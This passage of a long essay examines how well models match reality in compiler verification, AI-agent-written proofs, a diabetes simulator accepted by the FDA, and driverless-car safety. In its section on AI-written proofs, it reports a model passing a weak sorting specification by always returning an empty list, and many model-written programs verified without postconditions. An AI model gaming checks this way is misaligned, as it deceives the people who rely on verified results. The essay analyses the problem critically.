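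A later audit supports this. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed the known problems in CompCert and two variants and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, where unproved code expands the instructions and prints them as text. In one variant, this stage printed the "nand" instruction as "and", which gives the opposite result.

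They also describe a kind of error that is harder to notice. In CompCert's model, several instructions left certain registers (the processor's small stores for numbers) unchanged, but the real instructions overwrote them. This apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert did not keep anything it needed in those registers. If a developer had added a common optimization that did use them, every proof would still have succeeded, but the compiler would have produced wrong code. The model was adequate for the existing compiler but not for a slightly different one, much as the one-pole model of the 1982 plant was adequate only for weak feedback.

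### Fewer faults in fewer places

The two studies are evidence against the equal-difficulty reading of the relocation argument, at least for software of this kind.

Most of the faults could easily have occurred in similar software without any proof, because the 11 shim bugs and the six front-end bugs were in ordinary code. Verification introduces new places for error, namely the specification, the tools and the formal model of the processor. Only five of Fonseca and colleagues' 16 bugs were in such places, and none of the five made the existing servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues explain that faults became rare in the proved parts because proved code fails only when a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it.

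The remaining faults were also easier to find. The interface between proved and unproved parts was typically a few hundred lines long, in systems of tens of thousands of lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests mainly this interface, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They already knew the bugs when they designed it, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones. Still, most of the false assumptions were about things any network programmer can look up, such as whether a packet may arrive twice. By contrast, a protocol bug may show up in testing only under a rare combination of delays and crashes. Monniaux and Boulmé likewise thought that systematic testing would deal with most of CompCert's remaining faults.

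But the samples are small, and the proofs were expensive. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system core, needed about two person-years to build it and 20 to verify it. Yang and colleagues estimated that each compiler bug had cost them less than $1,000 to find. For many products, spending the money on testing instead would have been sensible. However, Csmith kept finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, whereas it eventually found no more mistranslations in CompCert.

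### Parts built to match their model

CompCert's record mostly supports Jon Barwise's optimism about models of computers. Hydrologists have to fit their model to an aquifer that nobody designed, but a chip maker publishes a manual and builds chips to match it, and customers return chips that don't. The 16-bit limit missing from CompCert was in a document anyone could read.

Validating a processor model therefore mostly means comparing it with the manual and running instructions on real chips. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend this as the main way to increase trust in CompCert, and cite a formal model of ARM processors that researchers have tested against ARM's validation suite. Unlike an aquifer model, which has to be built separately for each aquifer, one good processor model also covers millions of nearly identical chips.

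Engineers can also fix a mismatch between a model and software by changing either one, whereas nobody can remove the gravel channels from an aquifer to make it match the equations. Chapar's developers could have changed the model to allow for duplicate packets and proved the system again, or switched to a protocol that discards duplicates, which would have made the old model true.

This advantage has limits. Chips break, as the 46-cent one at NORAD did, and the software underneath a proved program may have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a common data-compression library. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code on which the program ran. Manufacturers also can't build people's wishes to match a specification, so somebody has to work out what people want and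 write it down.

### Proofs written by AI agents

That work matters more now that proofs have become easier to produce. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the verification firm Theorem. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method works and what people still have to trust.

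Many libraries come with a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds random data to the library to see if it crashes. The method turns each harness into a theorem that the harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. An agent then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long. The proof checker Rocq checks it, so nobody needs to read it. If the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. The agent found hundreds of bugs this way. People still have to trust Rocq, the harness, and a formal model of the processor and operating system. The model describes a RISC-V processor running one thread at a time, whereas most laptops and servers have other processors and run many threads at once.

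Lim and colleagues worry most about the harness. In an example of their own, a library lets other programs read a block of data in pieces. The library should limit each request to the data that is left, but instead limits it to the total size of the block. Suppose the block is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end, into memory that may contain anything. The harness reads only once, so it never crashes, and the proof about it is correct even though the library has the bug.

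The researchers write that the bottleneck has shifted "from *how* to prove to *what* to prove". They have built harnesses for 29 libraries that are meant to cover every legal sequence of calls, though these are harder to prove. They don't estimate how many of the 123 libraries still contain bugs of this kind, and their research group has a stake in the answer. The example is realistic, because programs commonly read data in pieces.

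Agents often write the specification as well as the code, and the specification may leave out what the program is supposed to do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model made ten attempts at each of 164 small problems, and Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would finish running, but not that they would give the right answer. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed demanding tests, so at least 355 accepted programs failed them. The model was following examples that contained no postconditions, so the figures reflect the method more than the model's ability.

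Vempaty and colleagues' own system does better, accepting a program only if its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (15 percent) still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues caution that some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from the specifications. Passing the tests also did not show that a specification was good. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed, only 535 survived further checks, including whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

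Failure rates of 11 and 15 percent are closer to Bredehoeft's 20 to 30 percent for groundwater models than to the one in a thousand in the earlier example of a proved system. But these rates come from specifications that an agent wrote quickly for small exercises, not from ones that a team had reviewed for years.

### How a specification goes wrong

Some specifications are too weak. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task whose specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing the duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order, and a number to appear in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty list meets both conditions for any input, because it is in order and no number appears in it, whether once or at all. The model's program always returned an empty list, and the proof succeeded.

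Other specifications are precise but describe the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and proved it correct, including an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. One routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same error, so every proof succeeded. Published test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

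An agent that writes both code and specification may make the same mistake in both, which removes much of the protection that Fonseca and colleagues described. Suppose an agent misreads one task in ten when writing the code and one in ten when writing the specification. If the misreadings are independent, both will be wrong in one task in a hundred, and a wrong program can pass only if the errors match. If they come from a single misunderstanding, a wrong program passes in one task in ten. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) provides some evidence of such shared errors. It examined specifications that models wrote after being shown faulty code. When a specification wrongly approved the code, it was more often because the code had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12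 in one setting and 21 against 13 in another.

People make these mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports errors in specifications that engineers had written for a code library at Amazon Web Services. Some of the errors had remained for years, even though the engineers had measured how much of the code their checks exercised.

A correct specification helps an agent considerably. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents resolved 85.0 percent of a set of real software issues unaided. Asking them to write a specification first and prove their repair against it did not help. Given a correct specification, they resolved between 94.0 and 96.2 percent, depending on the verifier, although part of the gain came from learning which functions to change.

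Proof tools can also find some errors in specifications. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed all 2,705 specifications from 43 software projects. Agents could then submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference code violated it. These proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. They would not have exposed the faulty sorting task, because an empty list satisfies that specification. To catch that error, someone has to check whether the specification accepts an answer known to be wrong, such as an empty list for the input 5, 3, 5.

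## A diabetes simulator accepted in place of animal trials

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin pumps. A model of a patient might be expected to be as hard to validate as a model of an aquifer, because nobody designed the human body, whereas engineers can build a chip to match its manual. The simulator is a strong example of an explicit world model that people validated well enough for a practical purpose, even though its developers later found a serious error in it.

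In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that enables muscle and fat to take up glucose from the blood. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* puts the number of people with the disease in 2025 at 9.5 million. They have to take insulin for life. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which over the years damages the eyes, kidneys and heart, while too much can lower it within hours to a level that deprives the brain of fuel. Doctors usually aim to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

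In an automated insulin pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers the insulin under the skin. Engineers call this closed-loop control. The sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose, the insulin takes time to act, and the pump can't remove insulin it has delivered. An algorithm that responds to high readings after a meal may therefore keep adding insulin before the earlier doses have acted, causing glucose to fall too low a few hours later.

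### Equations for a patient

The universities of Virginia and Padova developed the simulator, which researchers call UVA/Padova. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, sets out its equations. Two of them track glucose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

Ġₚ = EGP + Ra − Uᵢᵢ − E − k₁Gₚ + k₂Gₜ

Ġₜ = −Uᵢd + k₁Gₚ − k₂Gₜ

Gₚ is the glucose in the blood and Gₜ the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver adds EGP and the meal adds Ra. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, Uᵢᵢ, and the kidneys remove E when glucose is very high. The terms with k₁ and k₂ describe the exchange between blood and tissue. Muscle and fat use Uᵢd, which depends on insulin:

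Uᵢd = (V₀ + VX)Gₜ / (K + Gₜ)

X is the delayed effect of insulin, and V is part of the patient's insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly the body responds to insulin. Other equations describe how food passes through the stomach and gut, how insulin travels from the skin to the blood, and how it reduces the liver's glucose output.

The model has 26 free parameters, and blood measurements of glucose and insulin are not enough to determine them. As Visentin explains, many combinations of production and uptake give the same curves, just as many combinations of recharge and transmissivity give the same water levels in wells. Researchers therefore used tracers, which are labelled forms of glucose that they could measure separately. They gave 204 healthy volunteers a meal containing one tracer while infusing two others into their veins. They could then estimate separately how much glucose came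 from the meal, how much came from the liver and how much the tissues used. The developers then fitted each part of the model to its own measurements.

The developers also needed patients who differed from one another, because an algorithm that suits the average person may endanger someone unusually sensitive to insulin. They created 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each a list of parameter values drawn at random from a distribution. That distribution was based on volunteers who did not have diabetes. According to *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014), the developers assumed that people with diabetes vary in the same way as healthy people, and changed some of the averages, such as raising the liver's basal output of glucose. They raised insulin sensitivity for the children and lowered it for the adolescents.

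### What the FDA accepted in 2008

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the evidence for the simulator; "in silico" means in a computer simulation. The developers checked whether the virtual patients reproduced the range of real patients' responses to a corrective dose of insulin, glucose curves from a trial in children, and curves from adults after researchers had deliberately lowered their glucose to a moderate degree. They also compared the simulated sensor's errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients. About 69 percent of the real errors and 67 percent of the simulated ones were within 10 mg/dL, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions. This is weaker than showing that the distributions match, since a small sample can hide a difference.

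The FDA accepted the simulator for one purpose, as a substitute for animal trials when testing control algorithms before any human trial. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the acceptance covered only single meals. In April 2008 the FDA allowed a human trial of an algorithm on the basis of simulation alone. Kovatchev and colleagues nevertheless described simulation as "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and wrote that it was premature to speak of FDA approval. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* both call the simulator "FDA-approved", which overstates what the FDA accepted.

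The best argument for the FDA's decision is that the simulator only had to be at least as informative as the animal trials it would replace, not as good as a human trial. A laboratory animal is also a model of a human patient, but researchers can't inspect its workings as they can a simulator's equations, or adjust its insulin sensitivity to match a particular child's. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that 300 virtual patients cover more of the variation between people than a small animal trial does.

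The simulator also allowed tests that would be unethical on a person. In one, a pump jams at its maximum rate and delivers its whole reservoir of 300 units of insulin in two hours. Starting from 110 mg/dL, the blood glucose of a virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin falls to 70 mg/dL after 37.5 minutes, by which time the pump has delivered about twice an average adult's daily dose. A patient with very low sensitivity takes more than two hours to reach the same level. An engineer designing an alarm for this fault could use these times to decide how quickly it must respond.

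An animal does have one advantage over a simulator, because its body has defences against low glucose that the simulator lacks unless its developers wrote them in.

### Too few episodes of low glucose

The 2008 simulator underestimated low glucose, the most immediate danger from an insulin algorithm. Visentin tested it against records from 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who each ate dinner and breakfast during two hospital stays, giving 96 glucose curves. For each curve, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same food and insulin as the real person and selected the one whose glucose came closest to the real person's. Low means below 70 mg/dL and high means above 180.

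| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time low | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Share of time high | 33.9% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

The test was lenient because Visentin chose the best of 100 virtual patients after seeing the real curve. Even so, the 2008 version produced only about half the episodes of low glucose. The 2013 version did much better, but passing a lenient test is weak evidence that it could predict a new patient's glucose. It also overestimated the time spent with low glucose by about half, though this is safer than underestimating it.

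Visentin, whose thesis adviser was Dalla Man, also wrote that before this project nobody had validated the simulator against clinical data from people with type 1 diabetes. This is hard to reconcile with the tests that Kovatchev and colleagues listed in 2009. Perhaps the difference is that in the earlier tests researchers checked whether the virtual population could produce realistic curves, while Visentin compared virtual patients with particular people who had received the same meals and doses.

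The error probably survived because of where the data came from. Healthy people's glucose rarely falls very low after a meal, so the 204 volunteers provided little information about that range. Experiments on people with diabetes had shown that insulin acts more strongly when glucose is low. In 2013 the developers therefore changed the equation for uptake by muscle and fat:

Uᵢd = [V₀ + VX(1 + r × risk)]Gₜ / (K + Gₜ)

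The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal level, grows as glucose falls towards 60 mg/dL, and stays constant below that. The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose and so helps the body recover from low glucose.

To test the new term, Dalla Man and colleagues used data from 32 people with diabetes, in whom researchers had gradually lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. They added the term to a simpler model, fitted it to the readings down to 60 mg/dL, and predicted the rest. The real readings were higher than predicted. The team had expected this because the simpler model left out the body's defences against low glucose, and they attributed the gap to that omission. Their explanation is plausible, but any other missing effect that raises glucose would have produced the same kind of gap.

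The correction affects the case of the jammed pump because, in the revised model, insulin begins to act more strongly as soon as glucose falls below its normal level. The time available for an alarm may therefore be shorter than in the 2008 simulation.

### The same meal at breakfast and dinner

Another fault did not surprise the developers. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for the same meal at any time of day. Real patients' insulin sensitivity varies over the day, and many people's glucose rises before they wake, which doctors call the dawn phenomenon. Visentin found that no single virtual patient could match the same real person's glucose curves for both dinner and breakfast.

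Kovatchev and colleagues had said in 2009 that they left out daily variation because nobody had measured it well enough. The simulator was accepted only for single meals, so this omission fell outside its accepted context of use. That context did include low glucose after a meal, which made the simulator's error there more dangerous. But restrictions are easy to forget. Kovatchev and colleagues illustrated the simulator with three days of three meals each, and Dalla Man and colleagues later warned that the results for this kind of scenario would not be realistic.

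To add the variation, Visentin used a tracer experiment on 20 people with diabetes. Their insulin sensitivity was lower at breakfast on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted the participants into seven daily patterns, estimated how common each was, and assigned one to every virtual patient. Twenty people is a very small sample for estimating seven frequencies. In 2018 the developers released a version with daily variation and the dawn phenomenon. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) states that this version reproduces the variation in clinical data and extends the simulator's validity to a whole day.

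### From virtual patients to real ones

Human tests began within months of the FDA's decision. The University of Virginia (2008) reported that researchers had tested an algorithm on five patients at the university since late June. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial with 20 adults in the United States, Italy and France. The researchers had designed the algorithm entirely in simulation in less than six months, and they say animal trials would have taken years.

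Each participant spent two 22-hour periods in hospital, three to four weeks apart. Participants chose their own insulin doses under a doctor's supervision in one period, and the algorithm chose them for 14.5 hours of the other. With the algorithm, episodes of low glucose at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64 to 78 percent. The trial compared the algorithm with the patients' own dosing, so it tested the algorithm directly but the simulator only indirectly. Still, it shows that a simulator that underestimated low glucose could help engineers design an algorithm that reduced it.

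*Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* directly compares simulated results with trial results, using a related method from Virginia that simulates individual trial participants instead of the 300 standard patients. The trial had tested an insulin pump in a hybrid mode, in which users still announce their meals, and in a fully automatic mode. The researchers simulated each participant in the mode that person had not been using, and compared the output with the trial's results in that mode.

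In hybrid mode, the simulation put glucose in the target range 84.89 percent of the time, compared with an observed 84.31 percent. In fully automatic mode, the figures were 76.58 and 77.41 percent. The confidence intervals allow for a difference of about four percentage points, or roughly an hour a day, small enough to pass the researchers' test of equivalence. The prediction of time below the range failed the test. It may still be accurate, but the researchers could not rule out a difference large enough to matter to patients. Low glucose was again the hardest to predict, perhaps because it is rare and brief and so provides less data.

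The simulator thus replaced animal trials, but clinical trials still had to follow, as Cobelli (2022) also describes in *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. Most of the evidence for the simulator comes from its developers, who also published its failures.

### How much evidence a model needs

In 2008 the FDA had no general rule for such decisions. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2018, a standard called V&V 40, and the FDA extended it in its guidance for medical devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The rule requires only that the evidence be good enough for a stated use, so it avoids the hydrologists' dispute over whether anyone can validate a model at all.

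FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the procedure in a 2024 agency webinar of the same title. A manufacturer begins with a precise question about the world, such as whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to bear. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The manufacturer then states the context of use, including what the model calculates and what other evidence will help answer the question.

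The next step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two components. Influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with laboratory, animal or clinical data. Consequence is how badly a wrong decision could hurt a patient, and how likely that harm is. A higher model risk calls for more rigorous evidence. For example, a manufacturer testing the implant model in a laboratory could use one sample, several, or enough for reliable statistics, and a medium risk could justify using several.

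V&V 40 assumes that manufacturers will validate a model with controlled laboratory tests, which suits implants better than virtual patients. The FDA's guidance recognizes eight kinds of evidence, including a comparison between a group of virtual patients and data from a real population, even if nobody has validated each virtual patient separately. The developers of the diabetes simulator had relied on such comparisons in 2008.

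By these criteria, the simulator's influence on the first human trial was high, because the FDA had no animal data for the algorithm. The consequence of an error was limited, because the participants were in hospital, where staff could measure their glucose and treat them. If a company had asked to sell the pump on the same evidence, the influence would have been just as high and the consequence far worse, because patients would have used the pump at home, including while asleep, with nobody monitoring them.

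The guidance does not specify how much evidence is enough for any type of device. The manufacturer proposes a plan, and the FDA recommends discussing it with the agency before carrying it out. This still leaves much to judgement, but the FDA makes the decision, and a company can't loosen the requirement on its own when its model fails to meet it. The guidance applies to models built from physical or biological principles and excludes those that rely on machine learning alone.

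Drug policy has moved in the same direction. In December 2022 Congress removed the federal requirement to test new drugs on animals and included computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, partly by using computer models of toxicity. Neither change allows simulations to replace human trials in general.

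### Why validation was feasible

Developers could test the diabetes simulator much faster than hydrologists can test an aquifer model. A meal raises glucose within an hour or so, and most of the effect is over by the next meal. In the hospital stays that Visentin used, staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, or every 15 if low glucose seemed imminent. Developers could therefore see a wrong prediction the same day, and every trial of a new algorithm produced more data for correcting the model.

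The work of validating the simulator could also serve many uses. Dalla Man and colleagues report that 32 academic research groups had used it by 2014. Suppose a team wants to compare ten settings of an algorithm on 300 patients for a day each. Testing people directly would take 3,000 patient-days, but the trial by Cobelli and colleagues had 20 participants. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the simulator runs 24 hours of closed-loop control in under two seconds, so the same comparison would take less than two hours. The equal-difficulty reading of the relocation argument fails here, at least for choosing an algorithm that is safe enough to try on volunteers in hospital.

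An objection to the simulator would be harder to reject for a pump that people use at home for years. Those people exercise, fall ill and forget to announce meals, and *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* points out that the simulator does not model physical activity. To test longer use, researchers have relied on longer human trials. U.S. Pharmacist's *New Intervention Improves Glycemic Coverage* describes a six-month trial with 168 participants, 112 of whom used a closed-loop system. The trial's investigators included Boris Kovatchev, a developer of the simulator.

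## Driving: counting miles and proving safety from a model of traffic

Some developers of driverless cars test behaviour directly, by putting cars on the road and counting crashes. Others write down a model of traffic and prove from it that a car following certain rules will not cause a crash. Their results provide a fairly direct test of the claim that validating a model is as hard as checking behaviour.

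### How many miles are enough

In 2013, traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without killing anyone to show that its fatality rate was no higher.

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is

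(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

If this chance is below 5 percent, a fleet with a failure rate of F would almost certainly have failed by now, so testers can rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−nF) to 0.05 gives nF ≈ 3, so after n miles without a failure the upper bound on the rate is

F ≈ 3/n

For a bound of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n has to be about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

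That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's death rate before it went on sale.

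Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set a stricter target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They assumed that the public would accept driverless cars only if they killed people a thousand times less often than human drivers do, or about once in a billion hours. They estimated that a test would have to cover 30 billion miles. A car that only just met the target would be expected to kill one person in that distance, so the 3/n rule would triple it to 90 billion.

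### New software and rare conditions

The 3/n rule assumes the same driver drove every mile, but developers keep changing the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even one new line of planning code means restarting the count, since nobody can know whether it has introduced a new failure. That is too strict for most changes. But a developer who wants to count the old miles has to argue that the change could not have affected them, and that argument depends on a model of how the software works.

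The rule also gives only a weak bound for rare conditions. Suppose snow makes up a thousandth of a fleet's driving. After 275 million miles without a death, the cars have driven only 275,000 miles in snow, so the upper bound on the death rate in snow is one per 92,000 miles, a thousand times weaker than the overall bound. A fleet that never drives in snow provides no direct evidence about driving in snow. Developers can also build up a large total on empty roads.

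Some dangerous situations are too unusual to have a name. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe one in which a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023. No number of ordinary miles could have shown how its cars would respond to a person thrown in front of them.

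### Waymo's crash record

The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs a self-driving taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
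|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 percent. Injuries from rear-end crashes fell the least, by 48 percent.

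Waymo takes the human figures from police records and weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it raises the human injury rate to compensate. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too little on them, and it cannot adjust for time of day. It relies on police reports for serious injuries, and leaves a crash out of that count if it can't obtain the report in time.

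Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provided an outside check on Waymo's analysis of its own product. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. They still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage.

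The two analyses find very similar reductions in injury crashes but differ on how often people crash. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo concentrates on the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Even a test of behaviour therefore depends on a model, in this case of how often people would have crashed on the same trips. Waymo's cars still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either estimate, since their rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about half the lower human figure.

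Another possible bias is that nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they opened fell by about as much as injuries did.

The data show that this fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the city streets where it operates. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The data do not cover driving in snow, and other companies' cars may be better or worse.

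It also doesn't settle how the fleet compares with human drivers on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers would average only about 1.1 over that distance and would have none about one time in three. Over 271 million miles, they would average about six. If the fleet had only one, that would be good evidence of an improvement, but three would be weak evidence. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

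Waymo also pools the miles of all its software releases. This matters less for serious injuries than for deaths. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before Waymo could show that it was better than the human rate of 0.21 per million. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this could take a few weeks. For fatal crashes, at the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, it would take about 136 million miles. In both cases, Waymo gets this evidence only after the release has driven among the public.

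### A proof that a car keeps its distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted evidence that would be available earlier. They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules with a proof that a car obeying them will never cause a crash if certain assumptions hold. Other drivers could still crash into the car. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, it can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it, and it could avoid all such positions only by staying off the road.

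RSS turns five pieces of ordinary advice into mathematics. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way, should take care where the view is blocked, and should avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another. The rule about the car in front is the simplest. Its worst case is that the lead car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The car behind takes a moment to respond and then brakes too. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

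d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the lead car, ρ is the response time, and a is the maximum acceleration of the car behind during that time. The car behind can always brake at b or harder, and the lead car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the lead car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

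Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b is 5 and B is 8. Then

d = 15 + 0.4 + 99.2 − 56.3 ≈ 58 metres

The rest of the proof works by induction. The car begins with a safe gap. As soon as the gap shrinks to d, the car must begin its response, and the formula guarantees that it can stop in time even in the worst case. It may stop braking once the gap is safe again, and if it has come to a halt it must wait for a safe gap before moving. Each episode therefore begins and ends with the car in a safe position, so the same argument applies to the next one. The car can apply the rules to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit, without predicting how all the vehicles will interact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked version of the proof for following in a lane.

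The proof does not depend on how the car normally chooses its actions. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which an unproved controller, which could be a neural network, drives the car. When the gap becomes too small, a monitor switches control to a simple braking program until the gap is comfortably safe. For this kind of crash, the design deals with the problem of new software, because the developer can replace the network as often as necessary without repeating the proof.

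### What the distance formula assumes

The required gap depends heavily on numbers that cannot be known exactly from the car. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the gap in the example.

| Changed assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 70 m |
| A steep hill, falling 1 metre in 10, takes 1 m/s² from both cars' braking | 75 m |
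| The car behind can brake at only 4 m/s² | 83 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 84 m |
| The lead car can stop instantly | 115 m |

If the car behind keeps a gap of 58 metres and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the car behind can hit it at about 24 miles per hour. The proof would still be correct, because it covers only lead cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

Values cautious enough to almost never be wrong would make the car of little use. If every car in a lane were 5 metres long and kept the 58-metre gap, about 1,700 cars an hour could pass. With a 115-metre gap, only about 900 could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values, which determine what each driver may assume about the others. A company whose cars met the official values could then say that its car had behaved responsibly even in a crash that a larger gap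 would have prevented.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how well the formula's assumptions match real roads. Few cars are designed to brake harder than about 10 m/s², but owners can fit better brakes and tyres. A car's own stopping ability is also uncertain, because its brakes may be worn, overheated or wet from a puddle, and its tyres have less grip left for stopping in a tight bend. The formula also assumes the distance to the lead car is known exactly, but sensors measure it with some error.

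Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula misses, and corrected it. The original formula compares where the two cars come to rest, which is enough if the lead car can brake harder than the one behind, as the original proof assumed. Suppose the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and is following a heavy lorry that can manage only 5, with the other numbers as before. The car would stop in so much less distance than the lorry that the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the lorry begins to slow half a second before the car does, and in that time the car may be speeding up. It needs a gap of about 3.7 metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still moving. A car programmed always to assume that the lead vehicle has better brakes than its own won't make this mistake, but a developer could introduce it by using information about a particular lorry to shorten the gap.

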